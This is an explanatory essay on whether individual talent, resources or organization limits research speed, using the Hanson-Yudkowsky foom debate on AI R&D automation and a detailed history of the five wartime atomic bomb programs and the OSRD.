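# Research organization versus individual talent in determining the speed of automated research

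## The question and why AI forecasts depend on it

The speed of scientific research depends on who does the work, how many people do it, what equipment they have and how well they coordinate their work. Economists and historians have argued for decades over which of these matters most. The question now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies have begun to hand parts of their own research to AI systems. If an AI system can do the work of a good researcher, a company can run many copies of it. How much this would speed up research depends on what was limiting it before.

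The best-known test case comes from the Second World War. Germany had been a leader in physics for decades, and it started early on nuclear energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Its scientists never got a reactor working, let alone built a bomb. The United States, which left its own program to a badly run committee for the first years, dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the wartime efforts "something of a natural experiment", since all five major powers made an attempt. (A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes one input for some groups and not for others, so that they can estimate its effect.)

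The German and American atomic efforts make a messy experiment, because money, people and management all differed at once. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb program. It had a uranium research project with a budget of about 10 million Marks, against 2 billion dollars for the American effort, and its physicists never worked out how a bomb would function. If that is right, the German physicists' talent was never tested in the way the usual account assumes.

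### One gap, four explanations

Talent here means the ability of individual researchers, human or AI, to have good ideas and carry them out, not the number of researchers. Resources are what researchers work with, such as money, materials, laboratories and computing power. Organization covers who sets the aims, who shares what with whom, and how a group divides, checks and passes on its work. Coordination is the part of organization that lets many researchers build on one another's work instead of duplicating or obstructing it.

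Two hypothetical laboratories look for new alloys. Lab A has six researchers who each find two good alloys a year, so it produces twelve. Lab B produces four, which could have several explanations. It may have six weaker researchers who each find one good alloy every eighteen months, or only two researchers who are as good as Lab A's. It may have six excellent researchers with twelve sound ideas a year, but a furnace that can test only four. Or it may have six excellent researchers and enough furnace capacity, but split the staff into three pairs and forbid the pairs to talk to each other, so all three find the same four alloys.

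All these versions of lab B look the same from outside, but they respond very differently to new staff. Doubling the headcount takes both the lab with weak researchers and the lab with few researchers from four alloys to eight. The lab with the small furnace stays at four. The secretive lab also stays at four if it puts the newcomers into three more silent pairs, because all six pairs find the same four alloys. Real laboratories tend to have several of these problems at once, which is a large part of why people still disagree.

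### AI that builds AI

Making a better AI model takes research. People think up changes to the training method, write the code, try the changes on small models, read the results and then spend months training a large one. AI research and development (R&D) automation means using AI systems to do this work.

The result could be a feedback loop in which better AI systems do better research, which yields still better systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The term now refers to a predicted period in which AI systems improve AI systems at a fast and possibly rising rate.

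A loop need not explode, though. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k might be 2.3.

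Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI. In the "fizzle", each round of improvement yields a smaller gain than the one before. Engineers could build millions of minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's and get only slightly more work from them than from one, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. In the "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "explosion", one AI system improves itself so quickly that no one else can keep up.

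### What happens when talent comes in copies

A human scientist needs decades of upbringing and schooling, and no known training method produces another Einstein. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that AI removes that obstacle, because people could easily copy an artificial mind and each copy would start with everything its predecessors had learned.

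If talent is the main limit on research, progress could speed up sharply once an AI system matches a top researcher, because its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. If organization is the main limit, the outcome depends on how well the copies coordinate. They might do badly, since a million copies of one researcher could all have the same idea at once. They might also do far better than people, who cannot transfer their full understanding of a problem directly to a colleague.

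AI research is also limited by compute, the computing power available to run AI systems, train them and test ideas about them. Clever researchers with a fixed supply of chips can choose their experiments better, but they can run only so many, and that caps the gain. AI researchers also have to run on chips, so each extra copy may take computing power away from the experiments.

### Bright researchers or thousands of small insights

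Many of today's positions go back to an argument that began on a blog in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting this to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

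In the live debate, Yudkowsky said that building AI depended on "finding bright enough researchers", bringing them together and letting them work without progress reports. He did not think anyone could solve the problem by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it. In his 2013 paper, he argues that human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The world had vastly more scientists in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, but he sees no more change in the later period than in the earlier one. This is his impression, not a measurement, and he admits to only a distant grasp of most fields.

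Yudkowsky's most vivid example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team", which chose its moves by vote. About five thousand people voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far above the level of its best member, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes the result to show how much a crowd loses when its members can share thoughts only through speech. But Kasparov was apparently reading the team's forum during the game, and Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that this substantially weakens the evidence.

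Some of Yudkowsky's explanations for why science might scale so badly would also apply to AI. Problems may get harder as fields use up the easy ones, or each discovery may depend on the last, so that extra people have nothing useful to do. His other explanations are about human failings. Scientists cling to old theories until they retire. An organization may have room for only one to five "heroes", and everybody else stops trying once those places are filled. Funders cannot tell people who do science from people who publish papers.

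Yudkowsky leans toward the human explanations, which is odd for someone usually placed on the side of talent. He thinks bad organization wastes a great deal of humanity's research effort. He is confident in AI partly because he believes it would avoid this waste by copying skills and half-finished analyses from one mind to another, and by replacing years of schooling with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein".

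Hanson explored the question by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key ideas years before almost anyone else and a skilled group building tools for building better tools, but the group never became radically productive. Hanson argued that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Engelbart also lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, however, so lack of money may explain part of the outcome.

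In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after their live debate, Hanson (2011) narrowed the disagreement to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If one insight could make an AI much better at finding the next, a small team might get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson considers such insights very rare. He points to Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which soon ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that it knew too little. Yudkowsky had already replied in the debate that Lenat had since spent about fifteen years filling a successor, Cyc, with knowledge, and that Cyc had not taken off either.

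Hanson accepts that change could be fast. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's model of an economy run by copies of human minds has world output doubling every few months. Hanson disputes that the change would start in one place, with one team. Both men can cite AI progress since then as support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described its GPT-4 model as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Others reply that the transformer, the design behind both models, was one simple idea, and that much of the remaining gain came from more compute.

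### Are lone geniuses real?

The writer Chris Hallquist could not see why Yudkowsky thought an organization as small as MIRI might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. Hallquist (2013), in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, suggests that people habitually give lone geniuses too much credit for progress. Einstein supplied an early piece of the theory behind the atomic bomb, which took decades of further physics and a project of more than 100,000 people, yet some people believe he invented it. Thomas Edison's greatest invention may have been his laboratory full of employees. Nobel committees can split a prize among at most three people, and they have split prizes more often over the years.

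Hallquist agrees with Yudkowsky that doubling the researchers rarely halves the time, but he doubts that the scaling is ludicrously bad and thinks that harder problems explain much of the slowdown. He cites long author lists as evidence that modern science takes many people, but the work might still have depended on the best two or three. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he suspected the easiest route to general AI was to use lots of people and computing power, but hoped that a small group with rare philosophical skill might still get there first.

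*The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* makes the opposite complaint, that denying the existence of lone geniuses has become a cliché. It argues that Newton, Darwin and Einstein talked to other people but did most of the work themselves. Kary Mullis thought of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way to copy DNA, while driving along a highway, and his colleagues failed to see its potential when he presented it. But two scientists had described a similar process 17 years earlier. Commenters added that Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret, relied on papers others published in those years and needed help to repair his proof.

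One commenter guessed that without Einstein, somebody else would have found relativity within 10 or 20 years. He meant this as a point against the importance of geniuses, but when the question is speed, it is closer to a point in their favor, because 10 or 20 years is a very large speedup.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a way to sort these claims. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a system to exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do things other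 animals cannot.

Faster researchers and more researchers help with different kinds of research. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A larger group suits work that people can divide into independent pieces, while a faster researcher suits a long chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before.

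A commenter in the reading group argued that science's limiting factor is "organizational". By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which he attributed to the scientific community's inability to absorb most of what it produces. Others blamed the loss of easy problems. A physicist described how research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, went from a fairly simple Nobel-winning experiment to very difficult layered constructions within a few years. He also asked whether anyone believed that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace. Another member complained that all of these explanations fit the same decline, so it can't be used to choose between them.

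### A joint warning in 2026

In the 2011 debate, Hanson could say that senior AI researchers mostly agreed with him. He cited a panel of the field's main professional association that had found the explosive view implausible, and he connected the panel with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Horvitz has since co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which takes that view very seriously. His 21 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI advances into months or less, and they urge governments to prepare for one. Their support doesn't make the forecast true, and some of them work for companies that are trying to automate this research, but it does show that leading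 figures in the field now take seriously an idea that was once argued about on blogs.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning better algorithms, data and code. A company can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They expect AI to automate most AI R&D within a few years, but they call the evidence that an explosion would follow preliminary and sometimes mixed. Three of the obstacles they list resemble those in the alloy laboratories: duplicated work, ideas that get harder to find, and too little compute for experiments. They also list tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that take months.

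Their estimate of the future workforce shows how much depends on the question of talent. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

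The division treats researchers as interchangeable, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, making each AI researcher modestly more capable could help more than adding another ten million copies.

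## Five wartime attempts to build an atomic bomb

Between 1939 and 1941 the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all began research on nuclear energy that might lead to a bomb. They started from much the same physics, because the first fission discoveries appeared in open journals, but their people, funding and management were very different. Ord compares the five programs to see which steps were hard, which programs got stuck on them and what helped those programs make progress again.

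### What a bomb required

Each fission of a uranium nucleus releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Natural uranium is poor material for this because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits easily, and the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting.

One route to a bomb was to separate uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a factory had to use the difference in their weight, which is just over 1%, and repeat the process many times.

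The other route used a nuclear reactor, then called a "pile". Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that a chain reaction can run in natural uranium, as long as a material called a moderator slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical moderators were very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. A running reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb, and chemists can separate plutonium from uranium by ordinary methods.

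The table draws mainly on Ord. The German staff and budget figures come from *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). The date of the first Soviet reactor comes from *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), which compares about 90 early reactor experiments in six countries.

| Program | Scientists | Resources | Political commitment | Main errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
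| United States | 6,000–10,000 | $1.83 billion; about 125,000 workers at the peak | Minor from October 1939, major from September 1942 | Assumed a bomb would use slow neutrons; gave up on centrifuges | Three bombs exploded in July and August 1945 |
| Britain | A small group, strong in theory | Too little industry to make bomb material in wartime | Moderate from 1940 | Rejected graphite; put the cost of a uranium plant over 40 times too low | Sent scientists to the US project in 1943; own bomb in 1952 |
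| Germany | Fewer than 100 staff across 22 institutes | About 10 million marks | Moderate from 1939; army withdrew in 1942 | Rejected graphite (perhaps rightly); kept to layered reactors | No working reactor |
| Soviet Union | About 20 in 1943 | A couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943 | Low from 1941, moderate from 1943 | Considered only even mixtures of uranium and moderator; missed plutonium | First reactor in 1946, bomb in 1949 |
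| Japan | About 100 researchers | Short of uranium | Moderate from 1941 | Not known to have seen the need for fast neutrons | No bomb |

The United States leads in most columns, so Britain is the more informative case. In 1941 Britain understood the bomb better than anyone but could not build one, so talent alone was not enough. The best way to separate the effects of management and money is to compare the American program at different stages, because the effort changed enormously while many of the leading scientists stayed the same.

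### How the American program changed

In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter about atomic bombs, signed by Albert Einstein and conceived by the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, then formed a Uranium Committee, which started with $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. By Ord's count, the government spent about $15 million in the three years to September 1942.

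Britain moved faster on theory. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. A French physicist had earlier put the figure at 44 tons. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, whose report of July 1941 described a workable bomb. The British sent a copy to Washington, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed for a bigger effort.

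In Reed's account, others share the blame with Briggs. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's new civilian agency for military research, was above Briggs and already knew in June 1941 that the British thought a bomb feasible. That month Briggs had a plan costing $583,000, and Bush's committee approved $241,000. Bush received the MAUD report that summer, and he asked the National Academy of Sciences for another review before committing himself. Oliphant probably sped up the work, but its leaders already had the news he brought.

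The academy estimated in November 1941 that a bomb would take three or four years and cost $80–130 million. Roosevelt approved its recommendations, and the army took over the program during 1942. The first commander, James Marshall, moved too slowly for his superiors, who replaced him in September with Leslie Groves. Groves had been overseeing all army construction in the country, including the Pentagon. Within days he was securing uranium ore, buying land and approaching contractors. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The program spent about $1.8 billion in its last three years, more than 100 times as much as in the three years before.

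Groves and his colleagues used the money to pursue several methods at once instead of guessing which would work. They built plants for three different ways of separating uranium, and reactors for plutonium as well. Late in the war they realized that the separation methods worked best at different stages of enrichment, so they used them in sequence. The uranium and plutonium bombs were dropped within three days of each other. Ord attributes this partly to careful timetabling, and to a budget that let managers add resources wherever a schedule slipped.

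Better organization may explain this, but the program received its top priority rating in the same month that Groves took command, and he had a larger budget than Briggs. We therefore can't separate the effect of organization from the effects of priority and money.

Some of the science was also moving quickly before Groves arrived. During 1942 Enrico Fermi's group built 29 test piles, first in New York and then in Chicago, varying the purity, shape or spacing of the materials from one pile to the next. Their estimate of k, the number of new neutrons produced per neutron in a pile of unlimited size, rose from 0.87 for the first pile to just above 1 in July. The first self-sustaining reaction followed on December 2, eleven weeks after Groves's appointment. A small, gifted group with a modest budget had done most of the work for that reaction, but producing kilograms of plutonium took the new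 organization and its money.

### Mistakes that nobody rechecked

Ord found that several good teams got a fairly easy step wrong early on and then built on the mistake for years.

The Americans assumed that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. But a reaction that relies on slow neutrons heats the uranium and drives it apart before much of it has split, so the bomb fizzles. The American program overlooked this for two years, until the British explained the problem and how to solve it by using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235.

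Soviet physicists understood fast neutrons, and they measured graphite correctly. But they considered only reactors in which the uranium was spread evenly through the moderator. In such a mixture, uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons while they are still slowing down. If the uranium sits in separate lumps, more neutrons finish slowing down in the moderator between the lumps. In July 1939, Szilard and Fermi had both seen the advantage of separating the materials, and within days Szilard thought of a lattice of lumps. The Soviets calculated in 1940 that their evenly mixed design needed enriched uranium, which made reactors seem unattainable. In 1943 their spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium, and the Soviet team discovered the lattice almost immediately.

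The German program stacked uranium and moderator in layers, which is better than an even mixture but worse than a lattice. Reed shows that the army physicist Kurt Diebner tried a lattice in the summer of 1942, at about the time Fermi was testing lattices in Chicago. Ord dates the program's first lattice to February 1945. In late 1943 Diebner hung 240 uranium cubes on wires in heavy water and got the best result of any German pile so far. Werner Heisenberg, the program's most famous physicist, ran a rival group in Berlin that kept building layered piles through 1944. It adopted Diebner's cubes only for its last experiment, in a cave at Haigerloch weeks before the end of the war. The researchers there estimated that the pile needed to be 50% larger to sustain a chain reaction.

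The German program is the best evidence in this comparison for the importance of coordination. One group took more than two years to use the better design that another group in the same program already had. Walther Gerlach, who took charge of the program in 1944 with full control of its funds, let the two groups carry on separately until almost the end.

#### The graphite measurement

Walther Bothe made the most famous error when he tested graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany then depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly attacked. The usual account blames Germany's failure to build a working reactor on this one sloppy experiment. The British also rejected graphite after a bad measurement, until the Americans corrected them.

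Park, Herzele and Koeth reject that account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They translated the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern software. Physicists use millibarns to express how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. A German colleague had calculated that carbon could work only if its value was below 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, and got 7.5 for the carbon in it after subtracting the absorption by the impurities he knew of. The true value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Most of the difference came from boron, a strong neutron absorber that Bothe did not know was there.

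Fermi nearly made the same mistake as Bothe. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, both men burned graphite samples to measure the impurities in the ash. Both found too little absorption because some of the boron had escaped in the burning. Szilard suspected this in America, but a physicist at the graphite supplier told him he was wrong. Wilhelm Hanle also suspected it in Germany, and by April he had found boron in Bothe's type of graphite. Fermi had measured pure carbon almost correctly in 1940, but Park and colleagues think flaws in his experiment gave him the right answer by accident.

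The Americans had better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, a residue of coal or oil. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a small firm in Pennsylvania that used unusually pure coke from a nearby oil company. A test pile with the firm's new graphite came very close to a chain reaction in May 1942. The government then took over the production capacity of the largest graphite maker, which had earlier told Szilard that research on removing boron was not worthwhile. Germany's best graphite had used imported American coke until January 1940. Its manufacturer then switched to poorer coke made from coal, at a time when the steel industry also badly needed coke.

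Even after the modern correction, Bothe's graphite has an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 to 5.5 for the types Fermi considered. A German reactor built with it would have had to be impractically large, so Bothe was roughly right about the graphite he could get, though wrong about carbon itself. Ord's statement that the Germans never discovered the error is also incorrect. An army review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron in the graphite, but its writers thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

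Communication was still poor. The army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. But better communication would not have supplied better coke, so I would count the graphite problem mainly as a shortage of resources.

In the other cases, a team seldom reopened a question it had answered wrongly until somebody from another program gave it a reason to. The British corrected the Americans on neutrons, the Americans corrected the British on graphite, and Soviet spies brought home the hint about reactors. Germany had no such partner and ignored its own rival group. This list is somewhat selective, because histories rarely include mistakes that a team caught within a week.

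### Insight and grind

Ord divides the work into "insight", meaning sudden progress by highly talented people, and "grind", meaning steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labor. Measured by cost, the American program was nearly all grind. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 60% of the money, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State took 20%. All the scientific work, including Los Alamos, accounted for about 8%.

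That 8% measures what scientists were paid, which is a poor guide to how much the project needed them. Doubling the science budget in 1943 would not have doubled the number of good physicists, because training a leading physicist takes longer than the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb. Radar and other war work also needed the same people.

The two bombs required different proportions of insight and grind. The uranium bomb was fairly easy to design because it fired one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel, but producing the uranium cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and yielded fewer bombs. Plutonium was far harder to explode. Reactor plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early, so a gun would be too slow. Los Alamos had to surround a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that crushed it evenly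 from all sides, a method called implosion. Ord thinks implosion would probably have come too late without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the explosives specialist George Kistiakowsky.

So a lot of money could replace some of the talent, but more talent could also have saved a great deal of money. The Americans tried to separate uranium in centrifuges, which spin a gas so that the heavier atoms move outward, but they kept adjusting a basic design that they should have replaced, and they gave up. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, all based on existing engineering. These centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

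The line between the two categories is blurry, as Ord says. Hanford counts as grind in the budget, but its engineers had to invent a remotely operated chemical plant. Hanford's first reactor also shut down soon after starting in September 1944, because xenon, a by-product, was absorbing neutrons. Adding more fuel solved the problem, but someone had to identify the cause first.

### Could one person change the date?

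Ord argues that individuals may have moved the date of a working bomb by a year or more. He lists sixteen main figures, and only four (Fermi, Lawrence, Kistiakowsky and Edwin McMillan, who discovered the element neptunium) are there even partly for their own technical work. The others include managers such as Groves and Briggs, go-betweens such as Oliphant and the Soviet spies, and heads of government. If Ord is right about them, the list supports the importance of organization at least as much as that of scientific talent.

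Scientific ideas often had several discoverers. Within about a week of the news of fission, three physicists or teams independently saw that a chain reaction might be possible. The Americans thought of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, the Germans in July 1940 and the British in early 1941. Losing any one of these people might have delayed the work by weeks or months. But the Soviets missed plutonium until their spies reported it in 1943, and the world's physicists and chemists had missed fission for four years while producing it in their laboratories.

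The effect of managers is harder to judge because nobody ran the same program twice under different managers. Popp and colleagues think that a well-organized and well-funded program could have done the preparatory work of 1939–1942 in much less than three years. A delay of a year or more is therefore plausible, but it would have been due partly to Briggs, partly to Bush and partly to the United States not yet being at war. Oliphant's visit may have saved only months, since Bush was already ordering reviews.

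The best numbers are for the Soviet spies, who by common estimates saved their program one to two years, but it is hard to credit that saving to one person. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on detailed plans of the implosion bomb, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also supplied information on it. A source code-named "Perseus" sent summaries of 237 secret papers in the spring of 1943, some of them on plutonium. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would have had less detail and might have taken longer, but they would still have known what to build.

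Ord acknowledges that his list is subjective and favors people whose effects turned out to be large and easy to see. His claim seems plausible for a few people in positions that nobody else could fill. It remains a judgment based on the history, because nobody can test how the war would have gone without Groves.

### The dispute over the German program

In the spring of 1942, the German reactor work was not obviously behind the American work. At Leipzig, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a sphere of uranium and heavy water that gave off more neutrons than their neutron source put in. According to Ord, this was three months before the Americans reached the same point. A hydrogen explosion destroyed the sphere in June. Heisenberg and Döpel predicted that about ten tons of uranium metal and five tons of heavy water would give them a chain reaction, but the last German pile contained only about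 a ton and a half of each.

Reed sees the contrast with America as evidence that complex projects need good management as well as capable scientists. His history of the German side supports this well. Two government offices started competing projects in 1939, and the army seized the other office's uranium. Control later returned to that office. But Reed also lists funding, priority, staff numbers and grasp of the science, and says Germany had fallen behind by orders of magnitude in all of them by late 1942. His comparison can't show which shortfall held Germany back.

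Historians also disagree about whether the Germans were trying to build a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the program, concluded that there had been no meaningful weapons work. In his 1947 book he claimed that Heisenberg and his colleagues had not understood the difference between a reactor and a bomb. If he was right, the German program failed for lack of talent, or at least of knowledge.

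The historian Mark Walker, who studied the secret German reports after their release, argues in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (A Weapons Forge?, 2014) that the physicists knew that reactors and uranium separation were two paths to a bomb, but felt ambivalent about the work. In a later book, which Popp and colleagues quote, he says that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The German state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, but the scientists did as much as they could with what they had.

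Thomas Powers made the boldest case for Heisenberg in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), which argues that Heisenberg deliberately kept the project from becoming a bomb program. Gottstein (2016) makes a milder case in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. He thinks Heisenberg honestly judged that a bomb was not feasible during the war, and was relieved not to have to choose between building one and risking his life by refusing. Heisenberg also mentioned fear of what might happen to the physicists if they promised a weapon and failed.

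Popp and de Klerk go further than Gottstein, arguing that the scientists, and even the army's weapons office, held back from success so that politicians would not demand a bomb. As evidence, they note that the physicists' reports contained no requests for more money, staff or equipment. The Leipzig group consisted of Döpel, his wife (a lawyer) and one technician. Groups working on the same problem never met to compare progress. About three quarters of the program's work was basic science.

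We can't infer a motive from these facts. Professors who wanted to do interesting physics and keep their students out of the army could have behaved the same way. Disorganization would also explain why the groups never met.

Some of the best evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg's first explanation of the bomb was badly wrong. Soon afterwards, in a lecture to his colleagues, he correctly calculated how much uranium a bomb needed. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb and could have found the missing information if he had tried. If Bethe was right, Heisenberg didn't understand the bomb during the war, as Goudsmit claimed, but Goudsmit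 was wrong to treat this as a measure of Heisenberg's ability.

Limits of individual talent were still partly to blame, however. Reed notes that most German piles had no control mechanism, because Heisenberg believed that a reactor would settle by itself at a safe temperature. Fermi built in several independent ways to stop the reaction. Nobody doubts that Heisenberg was trying to get the reactor physics right, so lack of effort does not explain his mistake.

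### What else differed

About half of the German nuclear physicists whom other researchers cited before 1933 left the country, and many of them, including Peierls, helped the Allies. It is therefore misleading to treat the German program as a test of the physics community that had led the world in the 1920s.

Industrial capacity differed too. The American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's and produced about three times as much electricity. One Oak Ridge plant used over 12,000 tons of silver borrowed from the US Treasury for its magnets. Ord argues that Germany had enough industry for a bomb, because it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the atomic project. Popp and colleagues give figures that contradict this, with about 2 billion marks for the rocket and 2 billion dollars for the bomb, at 2.5 marks to the dollar. The burden on the two economies was similar,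 but the dollars bought more. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, and that there was only a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs, even if a determined program had begun by about mid-1940.

Allied bombing forced the Berlin physicists to move part of their institute in 1943 and the rest later, and sabotage in Norway cut off Germany's supply of heavy water. Both harmed the German work, but the heaviest disruption came after 1942, so it can't explain why Germany had no large program by then.

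Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it decided not to try at scale. By December 1941 the German army had stalled outside Moscow, and its weapons office wanted results within about nine months. The office gave up control of the uranium work soon afterwards. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no method of enriching uranium on a large scale. Only months earlier, Roosevelt had approved a project that his advisers expected to take three or four years.

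Heisenberg's advice was more accurate about costs than the MAUD report, which got the Allies started. The MAUD report estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Speer now believed that a bomb was hopeless and put the money into rockets.

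## How the Allies and Germany organized other wartime research

The American atomic project began as one of dozens of research programs under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that Vannevar Bush directed. OSRD also worked on radar, short-range rockets, penicillin and malaria. These programs shared a director and a source of money but coordinated their researchers in very different ways. Differences in national wealth are therefore less of a problem when comparing these programs than when comparing countries.

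OSRD grew out of a one-page proposal that Bush took to President Roosevelt in June 1940. It started as the National Defense Research Committee, with eight members and no other staff, and got its final name a year later, when Roosevelt added a Committee on Medical Research. It spent $536 million, less than a third of what the atomic bomb cost, on more than 2,500 contracts. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) reconstruct OSRD's methods from official records and the accounts of people who ran it. They warn that some of those people had policies to promote after the war.

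### How OSRD ran a project

An idea for a weapon or instrument could come from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. A small section of specialists turned it into a proposal with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve urgent ones immediately. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programs had started in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than thirty committees of medical researchers graded them.

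OSRD hired other people's laboratories instead of running its own. In the summer of 1940 its staff surveyed the researchers and equipment at American universities, and they used the list, which they called "the Bible", throughout the war. They preferred contractors who needed the fewest new people and machines, which favored places that were already strong. MIT received 23% of the money, and the top ten universities received more than 60%. By October 1941 the work had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists.

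OSRD's contracts paid for research, not a finished product. Each contract named a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the contractor. Contracts usually ran for about six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD could review a project within a week. Most contractors began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

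OSRD also paid for contractors' indirect costs, such as buildings, heating and clerks, at a rate of 50% for universities and 100% for firms, according to Gross and Sampat (2021) in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*. The official principle was "no gain, no loss" (Gross and Sampat, 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*), but Gross and Sampat (2021) call the payments generous. OSRD was willing to overpay a little because it wanted institutions to lend it their best people.

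Patents caused more trouble because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and their own money building the knowledge OSRD wanted to use, and the government might have licensed the results to their competitors. OSRD then wrote a second clause that gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free license for military use. It kept the original clause for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, such as radar at MIT, and for most medical research.

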